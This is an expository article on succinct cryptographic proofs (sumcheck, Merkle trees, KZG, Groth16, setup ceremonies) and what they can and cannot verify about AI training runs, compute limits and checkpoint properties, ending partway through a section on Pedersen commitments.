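# Pairing-based SNARKs and hash-based STARKs for proving claims about AI training

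## What a succinct proof is and what the two families share

A succinct proof of computation is a short piece of data that convinces a checker that another party, the prover, ran a program correctly, without the checker having to rerun it. The theory dates from 1985, when Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, and also Babai, who had other aims, replaced the written proof with a conversation in which the checker asks random questions and accepts a tiny risk of error. Naive implementations would have taken the prover trillions of years even for very short computations, according to Thaler's textbook *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge* (2023). Cryptographers have since made such proofs practical, with much of the demand coming from blockchains. Of the two families covered here, pairing-based SNARKs (succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge) rely on elliptic curves, while STARKs rely on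 error-correcting codes and hash functions, which turn any input into a short fingerprint. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break the elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody knows of a comparable attack on the hash functions.

Suppose a trainer, the party that trains an AI model and makes the proof, claims that a training run followed a procedure fixed in advance and stayed under a declared compute limit. An auditor wants to check this claim but is not allowed to see the weights or the data. The check matters because outsiders see only the result of training, so a training pipeline can omit declared preprocessing, optimization or privacy steps without their noticing, as Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) point out in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*.

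The public part of the trainer's claim, called the *statement*, is that running a given procedure on an initial model and a dataset produces a final model within a given number of operations. The statement identifies the models and the data only by their fingerprints. The private part, called the *witness*, is everything that makes the statement true, including the weights, the data, and the activations and gradients of every step. Both parties agree on a test C, and the trainer claims to know a witness w for which C(x, w) = 1, where x is the statement.

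### What the auditor can ask of a proof

*Completeness* means that the auditor accepts an honest trainer's proof if the run went as declared. *Soundness* means that if no such run exists, no trainer can get a proof accepted, except with negligible probability. Thaler's formal definition allows an error probability of one in three, because repeating the protocol reduces it, but real systems aim for about 2⁻¹²⁸.

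In cryptography, a *proof* in the strict sense is sound even against a cheater with unlimited computing power, while an *argument* is sound only against cheaters who cannot break some piece of cryptography. Strong evidence indicates that a protocol for general computations cannot both send much less than the witness and be sound against such an unlimited cheater. The short "proofs" in this subject are therefore all arguments, and each relies on cryptography that a strong enough attacker could break.

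Plain soundness is too weak for the trainer's claim. Countless inputs share any given 32-byte fingerprint, so "there exist weights with this fingerprint" is true no matter what the trainer did. *Knowledge soundness* requires that the trainer actually have the witness. Formally, whenever a trainer can convince the auditor with non-negligible probability, an efficient algorithm can extract a valid witness by interacting with that trainer repeatedly. The trainer counts as having the witness because it could have computed anything the algorithm extracts this way on its own.

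*Zero-knowledge* means that the auditor learns nothing except that the statement is true. *A Survey on the Applications of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2024) gives the usual precise definition, which is that the auditor could have produced everything they saw in the exchange without access to the witness. The statement is still public, so a trainer who writes the compute limit or the model's size into it discloses them.

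Thaler calls an argument *succinct* if its total communication grows more slowly than the witness's size, and notes that many authors require it to grow only as a power of the logarithm of that size. For training, the gain is large under either definition. Xia and colleagues cite a prover that allocates about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total to prove a single low-rank fine-tuning step (one that trains only a small add-on to the weights) of a 7-billion-parameter model.

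### From a training step to a random check

The trainer first rewrites the computation as equations over a finite field, for instance the integers modulo a prime p, where every result wraps around to a number between 0 and p − 1. A matrix multiplication becomes many multiply-and-add equations, and a counter of operations and its comparison with the limit also become equations. Functions like the softmax are hard to express this way, so provers put valid input–output pairs in a table and show that every pair used appears there. Field elements are not floating-point numbers, so existing provers first round the model to integers or fixed-point values.

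An interactive proof then checks the equations in bulk. The most useful one for neural networks is *sumcheck*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised for checking a sum over a huge number of terms. Every entry of a matrix product is such a sum. Thaler has a 2×2 product over the field of five elements, small enough to follow by hand. Matrix A has the rows (0, 1) and (2, 0), matrix B the rows (1, 0) and (0, 4), and their product C the rows (0, 4) and (2, 0). Number the rows and columns 0 and 1. Each matrix then has a simple polynomial in the row x and column y that passes through its four entries:

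- A(x, y) = 2x + y − 3xy
- B(x, y) = 1 − x − y
- C(x, y) = 2x − y − xy

So A(1, 0) = 2, the lower left entry. The polynomials also have values at points like (3, 2), where the matrices have no entries, and the auditor checks at such points. Over a large field, the polynomials for two different matrices disagree at almost every point, so checking a random point will almost always expose even one wrong entry. The matrix multiplication rule also holds at all these points: C(x, y) = A(x, 0)·B(0, y) + A(x, 1)·B(1, y).

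With challenges chosen here for illustration, a run goes like this.

1. The auditor picks the point (3, 2). The trainer answers C(3, 2) = 3.
2. The trainer sends the polynomial g(z) = A(3, z)·B(z, 2), which works out as 4 + 2z + 3z². The auditor checks that g(0) + g(1) = 4 + 4 = 8, which is 3 modulo 5, as claimed.
3. The auditor picks z = 3 and computes g(3) = 2. This must equal A(3, 3)·B(3, 2) = 2·1, and it does.

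Suppose the trainer had reported 3 instead of 2 in the lower left of C. The claim in step 1 becomes 0, and the true g no longer matches it. A cheating trainer could send 3 + 2z + 2z², whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 0 modulo 5. That polynomial agrees with the true one only at z = 2 and z = 3, so the lie goes undetected with probability 2/5, and it would have gone undetected with the z = 3 used above. Two different quadratics agree at no more than two points, so in a field of 2¹²⁸ elements the same lie has a chance of at most 2 in 2¹²⁸. In general, with v rounds and polynomials of degree d, the chance of accepting a false claim is at most vd divided by the size of the field. A product of two 4096×4096 matrices takes 12 rounds, and the trainer sends three numbers in each. The trainer's extra work grows with the square of the matrix width, which is less than the work of the multiplication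 itself.

None of this uses cryptography. The soundness bound in MIT's lecture notes *SumCheck* (2026) holds even for provers with unlimited computing power, and a quantum computer does not help a prover guess a random number that the auditor has not yet drawn.

### Pinning the trainer down

The protocol is vulnerable at the last step, where the auditor needs A(3, 3) and B(3, 2) but, in the training case, may not see A or B. Letting the trainer simply report the two values would let it cheat. The MIT notes give an example over the field of seven elements, in which a prover sends 4x instead of the true polynomial 5 + x in the last round. All the round checks pass. At the random point x = 3 the false polynomial gives 5 and the true one gives 1, so only the final evaluation exposes the cheat. A prover free to make up that value could have reported 5 and avoided detection.

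The trainer must therefore commit to A and B before the questions start. A *commitment* is a short value that fixes some data (it is *binding*) and, in most schemes, reveals nothing about them (it is *hiding*). The simplest one to picture is a *Merkle tree*. Take the four entries of A, 0, 1, 2, 0, as leaves. With a hash function H, the trainer computes m₁ = H(0, 1) and m₂ = H(2, 0), then the root r = H(m₁, m₂), and sends only r. To open the third leaf later, the trainer sends its value 2, its neighbour 0, and m₁. The auditor recomputes H(2, 0), hashes the result together with m₁, and compares with r. Opening the same leaf as 3 would take two different inputs with the same hash, a *collision*, and nobody can find one for a good hash function. For a list of a billion leaves, an opening needs only about 30 hashes. This tree is binding but not hiding, because the opening reveals the neighbour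 and anyone can guess a leaf with five possible values by trying them all. Hashing each leaf with a secret random string before building the tree fixes both problems.

But the tree can only open entries, and the auditor needs A(3, 3), which is not an entry. This requires a *polynomial commitment*, a short value that fixes a whole polynomial and lets its owner later prove its value at any point the auditor names. Over the five-element field, a bigger Merkle tree could hold all 25 values of A(x, y). The auditor would then have to check that the 25 leaves come from one simple polynomial, for example by opening all the leaves along a random line and checking that they are consistent with each other. A full table is impractical for a field of 2¹²⁸ elements, so practical hash-based schemes such as FRI encode the data more compactly and test the encoding more efficiently. In curve-based schemes,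 the commitment is a weighted sum of fixed points on an elliptic curve, with the secret coefficients as weights. In the KZG scheme, the auditor confirms the evaluation using a pairing, a map that makes it possible to check one multiplication of hidden values.

Hiding the committed matrices does not by itself make the proof zero-knowledge, because the trainer computed g(z) from secret entries and its coefficients leak information about those entries. Sumcheck alone is not zero-knowledge (Thaler, ZKProof, 2020). *A Zero Knowledge Sumcheck and its Applications* (2017) fixes this by masking the secret polynomial. The parties run sumcheck on the sum of a random polynomial and a random multiple of the secret polynomial, so the messages no longer reveal the secret polynomial.

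### Removing the conversation

A live conversation convinces only the auditor who took part in it, because someone who reads the transcript later cannot tell whether the trainer and auditor colluded over the challenges. The *Fiat-Shamir transform* replaces the auditor's challenges with hashes. It applies to *public-coin* protocols, such as sumcheck, in which the checker only sends random numbers. The trainer computes each challenge as a hash of the statement and all messages so far, then publishes the whole transcript so that anyone can recompute the hashes. The trainer cannot choose g to suit the challenge, since changing g changes the challenge.

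Deriving the challenge from a hash lets a cheating trainer try false messages in private until one produces a challenge that lets it pass. In the five-element example, that takes two or three attempts. An error of 2⁻⁶⁰ may be good enough for a live protocol, where the trainer has to face the auditor again on each attempt, but it is too weak here. Thaler puts the 2020 cost of nearly 2⁶⁴ SHA-1 evaluations on GPUs at $45,000. The usual recommendation for non-interactive arguments is therefore 100 or 128 bits of security. The hash must also cover the commitment to A, because otherwise the trainer could wait for the final point and then pick a matrix that fits. Thaler reports that several popular SNARK deployments made this type of mistake by failing to hash part of the statement.

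### The same prover with curves or with hashes

Sumcheck needed only some way to get A(3, 3) from a trainer who could no longer change A, so it did not depend on how the commitment worked. Xia and colleagues call the interactive part and the commitment "largely independent choices". Thaler lists three systems that combine the same kind of layered sumcheck proof with different commitments: Virgo uses the hash-based FRI, Libra uses KZG, and Hyrax uses an elliptic-curve commitment without pairings. *MTU* (2025), a paper on proof hardware, describes multi-scalar multiplication, which is the weighted sum of curve points, and the Merkle tree as the two common building blocks of commitments.

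Whether such a system is secure against quantum attack therefore depends mainly on its polynomial commitment. It doesn't depend entirely on the commitment, because both families also use the Fiat-Shamir hash, which a quantum attacker can attack too. Thaler makes the stronger claim that the commitment alone determines quantum security. Swapping the commitment also changes how much computation the rest of the system needs, because curve-based systems compute with numbers about 256 bits wide and recent hash-based ones use 31 to 64 bits. Groth16, an important system with the smallest proofs of those Thaler compares, can't be split into a commitment and a separate protocol. It builds pairings directly into a different kind of proof and is not public-coin.

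The names obscure much of this. "STARK" usually means a hash-based argument without secret setup, but once Fiat-Shamir has made it non-interactive, it meets the definition of a SNARK, and Thaler simply calls FRI-based systems SNARKs. "ZK" is used even more loosely. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that people in the blockchain world often apply it to proofs that are only succinct. A trainer who relied on such a proof to hide model weights could expose them. "Pairing-based" and "discrete-log" also mean different things. The discrete logarithm is the secret number x behind a public curve point xG, and a scheme can rely on x being hard to find even if it uses no pairings. Hyrax, introduced in *Doubly-efficient zkSNARKs without trusted setup* (Wahby, Tzialla and colleagues), is one example. Dropping pairings can remove the need for a secret setup, but it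 doesn't protect against Shor's algorithm.

### The argument to test

The case for using hash-based proofs rather than elliptic-curve proofs for long-lived claims about AI training has four premises:

1. Auditors will still rely on some training proofs when quantum computers can break elliptic curves.
2. An attacker with such a computer can then forge elliptic-curve proofs.
3. The same attacker cannot forge hash-based proofs.
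4. Trainers can bear the price of hash-based proofs, in proof size and in proving cost.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. How long people will rely on a training proof depends on law, contracts and the pace of quantum engineering, so it can't be settled mathematically. The claims about forgery are mathematical, but the resistance of hashes is a well-tested conjecture, and Thaler and Xia et al. both qualify "post-quantum" with "plausibly". Evidence about which approach needs less computation is limited, because most provers for large models so far combine sumcheck with curve-based commitments. Even if every premise holds, the argument favours hashes only over curves, and a third kind of commitment, built on lattices, could still need less computation.

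## Which claims about AI training such proofs can support

In the previous section, the trainer claimed that the run followed a declared procedure and stayed under a compute limit. An auditor may also want to know whether the finished model does what the trainer advertises, and whether the trainer secretly trained anything else. A cryptographic proof can settle some of these claims completely and others not at all. Which ones it can settle doesn't depend on whether it uses curves or hashes.

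### Four claims and their witnesses

Let θ₀ be the initial weights, θ the finished *checkpoint* (a saved copy of the weights), D the dataset, and U the update rule. U computes the next weights from the current weights, the optimizer's internal state and a batch of data. The auditor sees θ₀, θ and D only as commitments.

| Claim | Statement | Witness |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of training | T applications of the public rule U to batches of D, in a fixed order, lead from θ₀ to θ | θ₀, D, θ, and all the weights, optimizer states, activations and gradients in between |
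| Checkpoint property | θ scores v on the public objective L when it runs on the test data S | θ and its activations on S |
| Compute limit | The trainer used at most B operations in total to produce θ | For the declared run, the same as in a proof of training. For anything else the trainer did, none |
| No other run | In a given period the trainer carried out no training except the declared runs | None |

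A model with one weight, θ, illustrates the difference between a proof of training and a proof of a checkpoint property. The model predicts θx, and its only training example is x = 1 with the correct answer 4. Each training step subtracts a quarter of the gradient of the squared error from the weight. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 2 and then to 3. The witness for a proof of training contains the weights 0, 2 and 3, the example, and the gradients −8 and −4. For a checkpoint property, an auditor might ask for the squared error at x = 2, where the correct answer is 7. The model predicts 6, so the squared error is 1, and the witness contains only the weight 3 and the prediction. A trainer who had copied the weight from a competitor could also prove that the squared error is 1.

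Some properties concern the training process itself, and proving them still requires proving individual steps. Xia and colleagues give the example of differentially private training, where the trainer proves at each step that it clipped every example's gradient and added the declared noise.

Proofs of training also reveal U, which is part of the public statement. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that these proofs do not hide the training process, which is often a trade secret.

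### Compute limits and undeclared runs

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). At the usual estimate of six operations per weight and token, a model with 100 billion weights reaches that threshold after about 17 trillion tokens. Enforcement starts from the developer's own count. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* notes that the rules in the EU, the US and China all include self-reporting, and says that self-reporting does not replace external verification.

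A proof of training lets an auditor check part of the operation count. If the architecture, batch size and number of steps are public, anyone can work out how many operations the declared run needed. But the proof only establishes that a path of this length leads from θ₀ to θ and that the trainer knows it. The trainer could spend 2 × 10²⁵ operations on a model, declare the result as θ₀, and prove only a fine-tuning run of 10²² operations. The auditor can block this by requiring that θ₀ come from a public random seed, but the trainer can still hide computation by having a large undeclared model write the training text. This worry is realistic because, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes, synthetic data generation may be a growing part of training. The path also excludes abandoned experiments.

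These proofs can't support the claim that no other run took place, because that claim doesn't have even a partial witness. If two trainers carry out the same declared run on the same data, and one then trains a second model in another building, both have the same statement and witness, so the auditor accepts the same proof from both. A better proof system wouldn't help, because it can only check relations between data that the trainer supplies, and the trainer with the second model supplies nothing about it.

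The auditor therefore needs evidence of what the hardware did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that firmware on AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory, and that trainers keep a transcript of each run which accounts for those snapshots. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up a secret stock, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used a tenth of the chips and left a snapshot on each, inspecting 44 chips at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one of those snapshots.

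*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a scheme in which a data centre registers what its chips did, a verifier confirms the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Suppose it has 10,000 chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. In 30 days they provide 7.2 million chip-hours, or about 10²⁵ operations. If confirmed runs account for 6.9 million of those hours, the rest would allow about 4 × 10²³ operations, a twenty-third of the EU threshold. A trainer who used the same remainder every month for a single hidden run would reach the threshold in just under two years, so the verifier has to add up the unaccounted hours from month to month. Proofs of training could confirm the entries, but they can't reveal unregistered chips.

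In nuclear inspections, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks separately whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues build on this distinction in a framework where a verifier must establish that declarations of compute use are accurate, that the declared uses comply with the rules, that known clusters have no undeclared uses, and that no hidden clusters exist. A proof of training addresses accuracy, and a proof about a checkpoint can address compliance. Since a cheater will choose the violation least likely to be detected, the regime is about as strong as its weakest part. If proofs cover the declared runs perfectly but the search for hidden clusters has a 30% chance of success, a cheater can use a hidden cluster and face a 30% risk of detection.

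Replacing a curve-based proof with a hash-based one makes cheating harder only if forging the proof would otherwise be the easiest way to cheat. The switch may also achieve little if the chips sign their logs with elliptic-curve signatures, because a quantum computer that could forge the curve-based proof could also forge those signatures.

Designers of such regimes have mostly preferred methods other than succinct proofs for checking declared runs. In 2023 Shavit called cryptographic tools for joint training and for proving inference "nonviable" for checking large training runs because of their inefficiency. His design relies on retraining from the transcript. To keep weights secret, Baker and colleagues suggest clusters whose security both parties can confirm, and Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on data that neither reveals to the other.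 Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that rules on data-centre computations cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort, and they too emphasize hardware.

In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" if and when they mature. His plan A is to rerun random samples of committed records, supplied by devices on the network cables, in an air-gapped environment. He also considers a model's total FLOP too coarse a measure because it reveals little about compliance with rules like approval before deployment.

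### Proofs of the training run

In *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023), Garg, Goel and colleagues formally defined what such a proof should guarantee and built one for logistic regression, a very simple model with roughly one weight per input feature. Their dataset had 262,144 records with 1,024 features each, about 4 GB. Generic proof systems would have been far too slow, so they combined SNARKs with *MPC-in-the-head*, where the prover simulates a joint computation by several imaginary parties and lets the verifier inspect some of them. The phase that depends on the data but not on the model took the prover close to an hour. The final phase took the prover under ten minutes and the verifier under half a minute.

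*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it describes as the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. Its prover, which runs on GPUs, can combine the proofs for many layers and steps, even though training computes them one after another.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) uses proofs of training to answer questions about the data. In its system, ZkAudit, a trainer first commits to every training example. The trainer takes the order of the examples from a public source of randomness, so that it can't steer the result by choosing the order. It then publishes proofs of gradient descent, batch by batch. Later, an auditor can send any function of the data and weights, such as a search for copyrighted works. The trainer returns the output with a proof that it ran the function on the committed data and weights. Without the proofs of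 training, the trainer could have committed to a clean dataset that it hadn't used to train the model.

ZkAudit has to train models in fixed-point arithmetic, where rounding can discard small updates. If weights are stored as multiples of 1/4096, an update of 0.0002 is about 0.82 of a unit, so rounding down would discard it, and a model whose updates are mostly this small would barely learn. Rounding to the nearest unit instead improved accuracy by up to 11%. Finer units make proving slower. For MobileNet v2, a small image classifier, proving gradient descent on a single image took 47.5 seconds with units of 1/4096 and 328 seconds with units of 1/32768. Verification took about 10 milliseconds in both cases. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues put the cost of an audit at as little as $108 for an image classifier and $10 for a simple recommender system.

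This fixed-point arithmetic limits what the trainer can prove about existing models. A developer who trained in floating point, as is normal, has no valid witness for the fixed-point statement, because the two calculations produce slightly different weights. ZkAudit also reveals the architecture, and it doesn't protect against poisoned data, since a developer can train correctly on a manipulated dataset. Its proofs use either KZG or an inner-product argument, both of which depend on elliptic curves.

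Later systems cover larger models. Kaizen proves that full gradient-descent iterations were computed correctly for an image network with 10 million parameters. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) includes VeriLoRA, which covers fine-tuning of large language models.

### Proving the result instead of the run

*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) presents a protocol that proves a property of a finished language model rather than of the training run, so the computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the number of training steps.

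1. The auditor chooses an objective, for example how well the model predicts the next token, and a range of acceptable scores. The trainer turns the architecture and the objective into a public set of equations.
2. The trainer commits to the weights.
3. Only then does the auditor choose the test sequences and send them.
4. The trainer runs the model on the sequences once, commits to the activations, and commits to the score.
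5. The trainer proves the layers one by one, from the last to the first, using sumcheck and lookup tables. The auditor checks that the claims about neighbouring layers fit together and that the commitments open correctly.

The trainer doesn't know the sequences before step 2, so it can't prepare for the auditor's test by training on them. The objective can also be the difference in loss between two groups of texts, as a fairness check, or the loss on a single document, where a very low value suggests that the model memorized it. Liang and colleagues cite a published case in which extra training on biomedical text lowered the loss on new biomedical text from 1.32 to 0.99. A trainer could use their protocol to support such a claim, although the auditor would need calibration data to choose the acceptable range.

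For four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and a test sequence of 512 tokens, proving takes 41 to 59 seconds on one A100 GPU, verification takes under half a second, and the proof is 17 to 20 MiB. At 13 billion parameters, proving takes 131 seconds. The trainer must also commit to the weights once per checkpoint, which takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models. At the reported rate of 124 to 142 seconds per billion parameters, the commitment would take about half an hour at 13 billion.

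Liang and colleagues estimated these times by benchmarking individual operators on synthetic numbers of the right dimensions and adding up the results, not by running complete proofs about real models. For the scaling study, they also interpolated part of the time for nonlinear operations. The totals therefore apply only to the operators they included. They compare zkLLMPoT with Kaizen, which needs about 15 minutes per training iteration for a much smaller model, but only Kaizen proves that a training step was correct.

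A test of 512 tokens is also short, so its average loss is imprecise. If the loss varied from token to token with a standard deviation of 2, and the 511 predictions were independent, the average would have a standard error of about 0.09. Neighbouring tokens aren't independent, so the real error would probably be larger. A difference of 0.33, as in the biomedical case, might still be visible, but detecting smaller differences would require more sequences and more proving time.

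zkLLMPoT's security also depends on elliptic curves. The sumcheck and lookup errors add up to less than 2⁻²⁰⁹, so the estimated security of about 127 bits comes almost entirely from two other terms, one for opening the commitments and one for the discrete logarithm. An attacker who can compute discrete logarithms could commit to one set of weights and open the commitment to another after seeing the test.

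The proof does not cover the training process, because its equations contain no backward pass, optimizer or training data. A trainer could have exceeded a compute limit, trained on forbidden data, skipped a declared safety procedure or stolen the weights, and still produce a valid proof as long as the model reached the score. The proof applies to an integer version of the weights. The auditor would need separate proofs of inference to know that the company serves this model to its users.

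Even the claim about the score depends on how the auditor ran the test. Choosing the sequences after the trainer commits keeps the trainer from training on them, but the trainer knows the objective in advance and can prepare for that kind of test. Anyone who receives the proof can verify the score, but has to trust that the auditor didn't leak the sequences before the commitment. The parties could remove much of that need for trust by drawing the sequences from a large pool with public randomness generated after the commitment.

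## Proofs built on elliptic curves and pairings

When sumcheck ends, the auditor still needs one value of a polynomial that the trainer keeps secret, such as A(3, 3) = 2 in the earlier 2×2 example. Most provers for language models supply that value with commitments made of points on an elliptic curve. Some of these commitments are secure only if somebody destroyed the secret used to set them up, and an efficient algorithm for discrete logarithms would break all of them.

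### Curve points and pairings

In cryptography, an elliptic curve is the set of points (x, y) that satisfy an equation such as y² = x³ + 4 over a large finite field, plus one extra point that acts as zero. A fixed formula gives the sum of any two points. Adding n copies of a base point G gives nG, which a computer can calculate quickly even when n is huge. For example, to get 52G, it doubles G five times and adds up 4G, 16G and 32G. Finding n from G and nG is the discrete logarithm problem. On a curve group with about 2²⁵⁵ points, the best known classical algorithms need nearly 2¹²⁸ steps to solve it.

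An auditor can use curve points to add hidden numbers. In the one-weight model from the previous section, the weight goes from 2 to 3 when the trainer subtracts a quarter of the gradient −4. If the trainer publishes 2G, 3G and −4G, the auditor can check that four times the new weight equals four times the old weight minus the gradient, since both sides come to 12G. But the auditor can't check the gradient this way, because it depends on the weight times the training input, and nobody knows an efficient way to get abG from aG and bG.

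A pairing makes one such multiplication possible. It takes a point from one curve group, with base point G, and a point from a second, with base point G′, and returns an element of a third group, with

e(aG, bG′) = e(G, G′)^(ab).

The auditor checks that a hidden c equals ab by comparing e(cG, G′) with e(aG, bG′). Both values lie in the third group, which has no further pairing, so the auditor can't multiply by a third hidden number.

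Only some curves have pairings that are both secure and fast. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) uses BLS12-381, where a point of the first group takes 48 bytes and a pairing takes one to two milliseconds. A point on the older curve BN254 takes 32 bytes, but cryptographers found better classical attacks on the curve's third group in 2016, and usual estimates of its security have since dropped from 128 bits to about 100.

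### KZG: one point per polynomial

Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg published the KZG commitment in 2010. Committing to a polynomial p and opening it at a point z takes four steps.

1. In the setup, somebody picks a random secret t, publishes G, tG, t²G and so on up to the highest degree needed, publishes G′ and tG′ as well, and destroys t. The published points are the *structured reference string* (SRS).
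2. The trainer commits by sending C = p(t)G. It doesn't know t, but it can add up the SRS points with the coefficients of p as weights.
3. The auditor names z. The trainer sends y = p(z) and a proof point π = q(t)G, where q(X) = (p(X) − y)/(X − z). This division leaves no remainder exactly when p(z) = y.
4. The auditor checks that e(C − yG, G′) = e(π, tG′ − zG′).

In a small example, the groups have 101 points, so multiples are taken modulo 101, and t = 7. The SRS is G, 7G, 49G and G′, 7G′. For p = X² + 3, the trainer computes C = 49G + 3G = 52G. The auditor asks for the value at z = 2, which is y = 7. The quotient is (X² − 4)/(X − 2) = X + 2, so the proof is π = 7G + 2G = 9G. The auditor compares e(45G, G′) with e(9G, 5G′), and both equal e(G, G′)⁴⁵.

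Suppose the trainer claims y = 8 instead. Dividing X² − 5 by X − 2 gives X + 2 with remainder −1, so a proof that passes the check would have to include the point (−1/(t − 2))G. The trainer can form any combination of G, tG and t²G, but dividing by t − 2 appears to require knowing t. The *q-strong Diffie–Hellman assumption* is that nobody can efficiently compute (1/(t − c))G from the SRS for any c of their choice. This is a stronger assumption than the hardness of discrete logarithms, because there might be a way to compute that point without finding t. Anyone who knows t can forge openings.

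Sumcheck needs polynomials in many variables, and a multilinear version of KZG provides them by using one secret per variable. It replaces the single quotient with one for each coordinate of the point. For A(3, 3) = 2 in the field of five elements, the identity is

A(x, y) − 2 = (x − 3)(2 + 2y) + (y − 3)·2,

and the trainer sends commitments to the two quotients, 2 + 2y and 2. A 4096×4096 weight matrix has 2²⁴ entries and therefore 24 variables. Its commitment is still one point of 48 bytes on BLS12-381. An opening takes 24 points, or 1,152 bytes, and the auditor computes 25 pairings, which at Sharma's speeds takes 25 to 50 milliseconds. The SRS for this one matrix size, however, has 2²⁴ points in the first group and takes up about 800 megabytes.

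Basic KZG is binding, but it isn't hiding because an auditor can test guesses against C, as with the plain Merkle tree. To hide the polynomial, Sharma adds a random multiple of X − z to it before committing, which leaves the value at z unchanged. But the trainer must then know z when it commits, and soundness requires the auditor to pick z afterwards. Kate and colleagues' own hiding variant avoids this problem by adding a commitment to a second, random polynomial, made with a second base point.

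A binding commitment may also guarantee less than a trainer's claim requires. Sharma's protocol considers a bank that suspects a company of training a credit-scoring model on the bank's customer records. The trainer commits to its dataset by columns for the proof of gradient descent, and again by rows so that the auditor can look up each record in the bank's committed set. Each commitment fixes its own polynomial, but the protocol doesn't ensure that the rows and columns contain the same data. A trainer could commit to the bank's records in the columns and other records in the rows. Sharma states as an assumption that the two match, and makes closing this gap the first priority for further work. The proofs are small, at about 80 KB per gradient step with 23 features and 256 samples.

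### Groth16: three points per proof

Groth16, which Jens Groth published in 2016, proves a whole system of equations with three curve points. Each equation must state that one weighted sum of the variables times another equals a third. The setup uses t and four more secrets, α, β, γ and δ. A proof consists of A and C in the first group and B in the second, and the auditor checks that

e(A, B) = e(αG, βG′) · e(P, γG′) · e(C, δG′),

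where P is a sum of setup points weighted by the public inputs.

The smallest interesting case is a single equation. The trainer claims to know a number w with w² = 9, modulo 101, and its secret is w = 3. Let α = 5, β = 4 and δ = 3. The trainer sends

- A = (α + w)G = 8G
- B = (β + w)G′ = 7G′
- C = ((α + β)w/δ)G = 9G.

The left side of the check has exponent 8·7 = 56. On the right, αβ contributes 20, the public input contributes 9 whatever γ is, and C contributes 9·3 = 27, for a total of 56. The check works because (α + w)(β + w) = αβ + w² + (α + β)w. A trainer who used different numbers w₁ in A and w₂ in B would need a C that contains βw₁ + αw₂, but the setup publishes only the bundled point ((α + β)/δ)G, so the trainer can't compute that C. The secrets γ and δ keep the trainer from moving terms between the public part and its own part. For larger systems, the setup encodes all the equations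 as polynomials evaluated at t, and C also contains a quotient that exists only if every equation holds. Real proofs add random multiples of δ to A and B, because otherwise an auditor could test guesses for w.

A Groth16 proof takes 128 bytes on BN254 (32 + 64 + 32) and 192 bytes on BLS12-381 (48 + 96 + 48), however many equations it covers, so a system with larger proofs can't be plain Groth16. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) places the image-network prover zkCNN "inside Groth16" and gives its proof size as 341 KB. But *zkDL* describes zkCNN as a layered sumcheck protocol, which fits that size much better.

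In exchange for the small proof, each system of equations needs its own setup. The point ((α + β)/δ)G in the example works only for the equation w² = 9. If a trainer changes the width of a layer, the batch size or the rounding unit, the equations change and the old setup can't be reused. In an audit like ZkAudit's, where the auditor may ask for any function of the data and weights, each new function would need its own setup. A KZG reference string, by contrast, works for every polynomial up to its maximum size.

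Groth16 is also poorly suited to large matrix products. Writing out the product of two 4096×4096 matrices directly takes about 69 billion multiplication equations, and the setup has to publish at least one point for each, or more than three terabytes in total. Sumcheck avoids writing out these multiplications.

### Setup ceremonies

Whoever runs the setup for KZG or Groth16 holds a *trapdoor* until they delete their secrets. In a setup ceremony, many participants therefore build the secret together so that no one ever holds all of it. The first participant picks a random share s₁ and publishes G, s₁G, s₁²G and so on. The next picks s₂ and multiplies each s₁ᵏG by s₂ᵏ, which replaces the secret s₁ with s₁s₂. Each later participant does the same.

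The toy secret t = 7 could have come from three participants with the shares 2, 3 and 18, since 2·3·18 = 108, which is 7 modulo 101. They would publish the lists G, 2G, 4G, then G, 6G, 36G, and finally G, 7G, 49G. Anyone can use pairings to confirm that the final list has the right form, for example by checking that e(49G, G′) = e(7G, 7G′). Participants also prove that they built on the previous list, because otherwise the last participant could replace it with a list built from their own secret.

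Even if the first two participants keep their shares and pool them, they know only that t = 6s₃ for some unknown s₃. Nobody can recover the trapdoor if at least one participant picks a random share and deletes it. The cryptocurrency Zcash relied on six participants in 2016. Ethereum's KZG ceremony, which ended in 2023, collected more than 140,000 contributions. Groth16 can reuse the powers of t from such a ceremony, but it needs a second round to generate the points that depend on the equations.

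An auditor who takes part in the setup and deletes its own share doesn't need to trust the other participants. A court or customer who receives the proof years later probably did not take part and has to trust those who did, since nobody can prove that they deleted a number. Deletion isn't always sufficient. In 2018 a cryptographer at the company behind Zcash discovered that the parameters published from Zcash's original setup, for a predecessor of Groth16, included extra points that allowed anyone to forge proofs without knowing any secret. The error was in the design of the parameters, so honest participants could not have prevented it. Deleting every share also doesn't protect against an attacker who can compute discrete logarithms, because that attacker can recover t from G and tG, which are both in the reference string.

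### Commitments without a secret setup

A *Pedersen commitment* to a number m is the point C = mG + rK, where r is random and K is a second base point. The number k for which K = kG must be unknown to everyone. The parties can ensure this by deriving K from the hash of a public phrase, so the setup involves no secret that anyone has to destroy.

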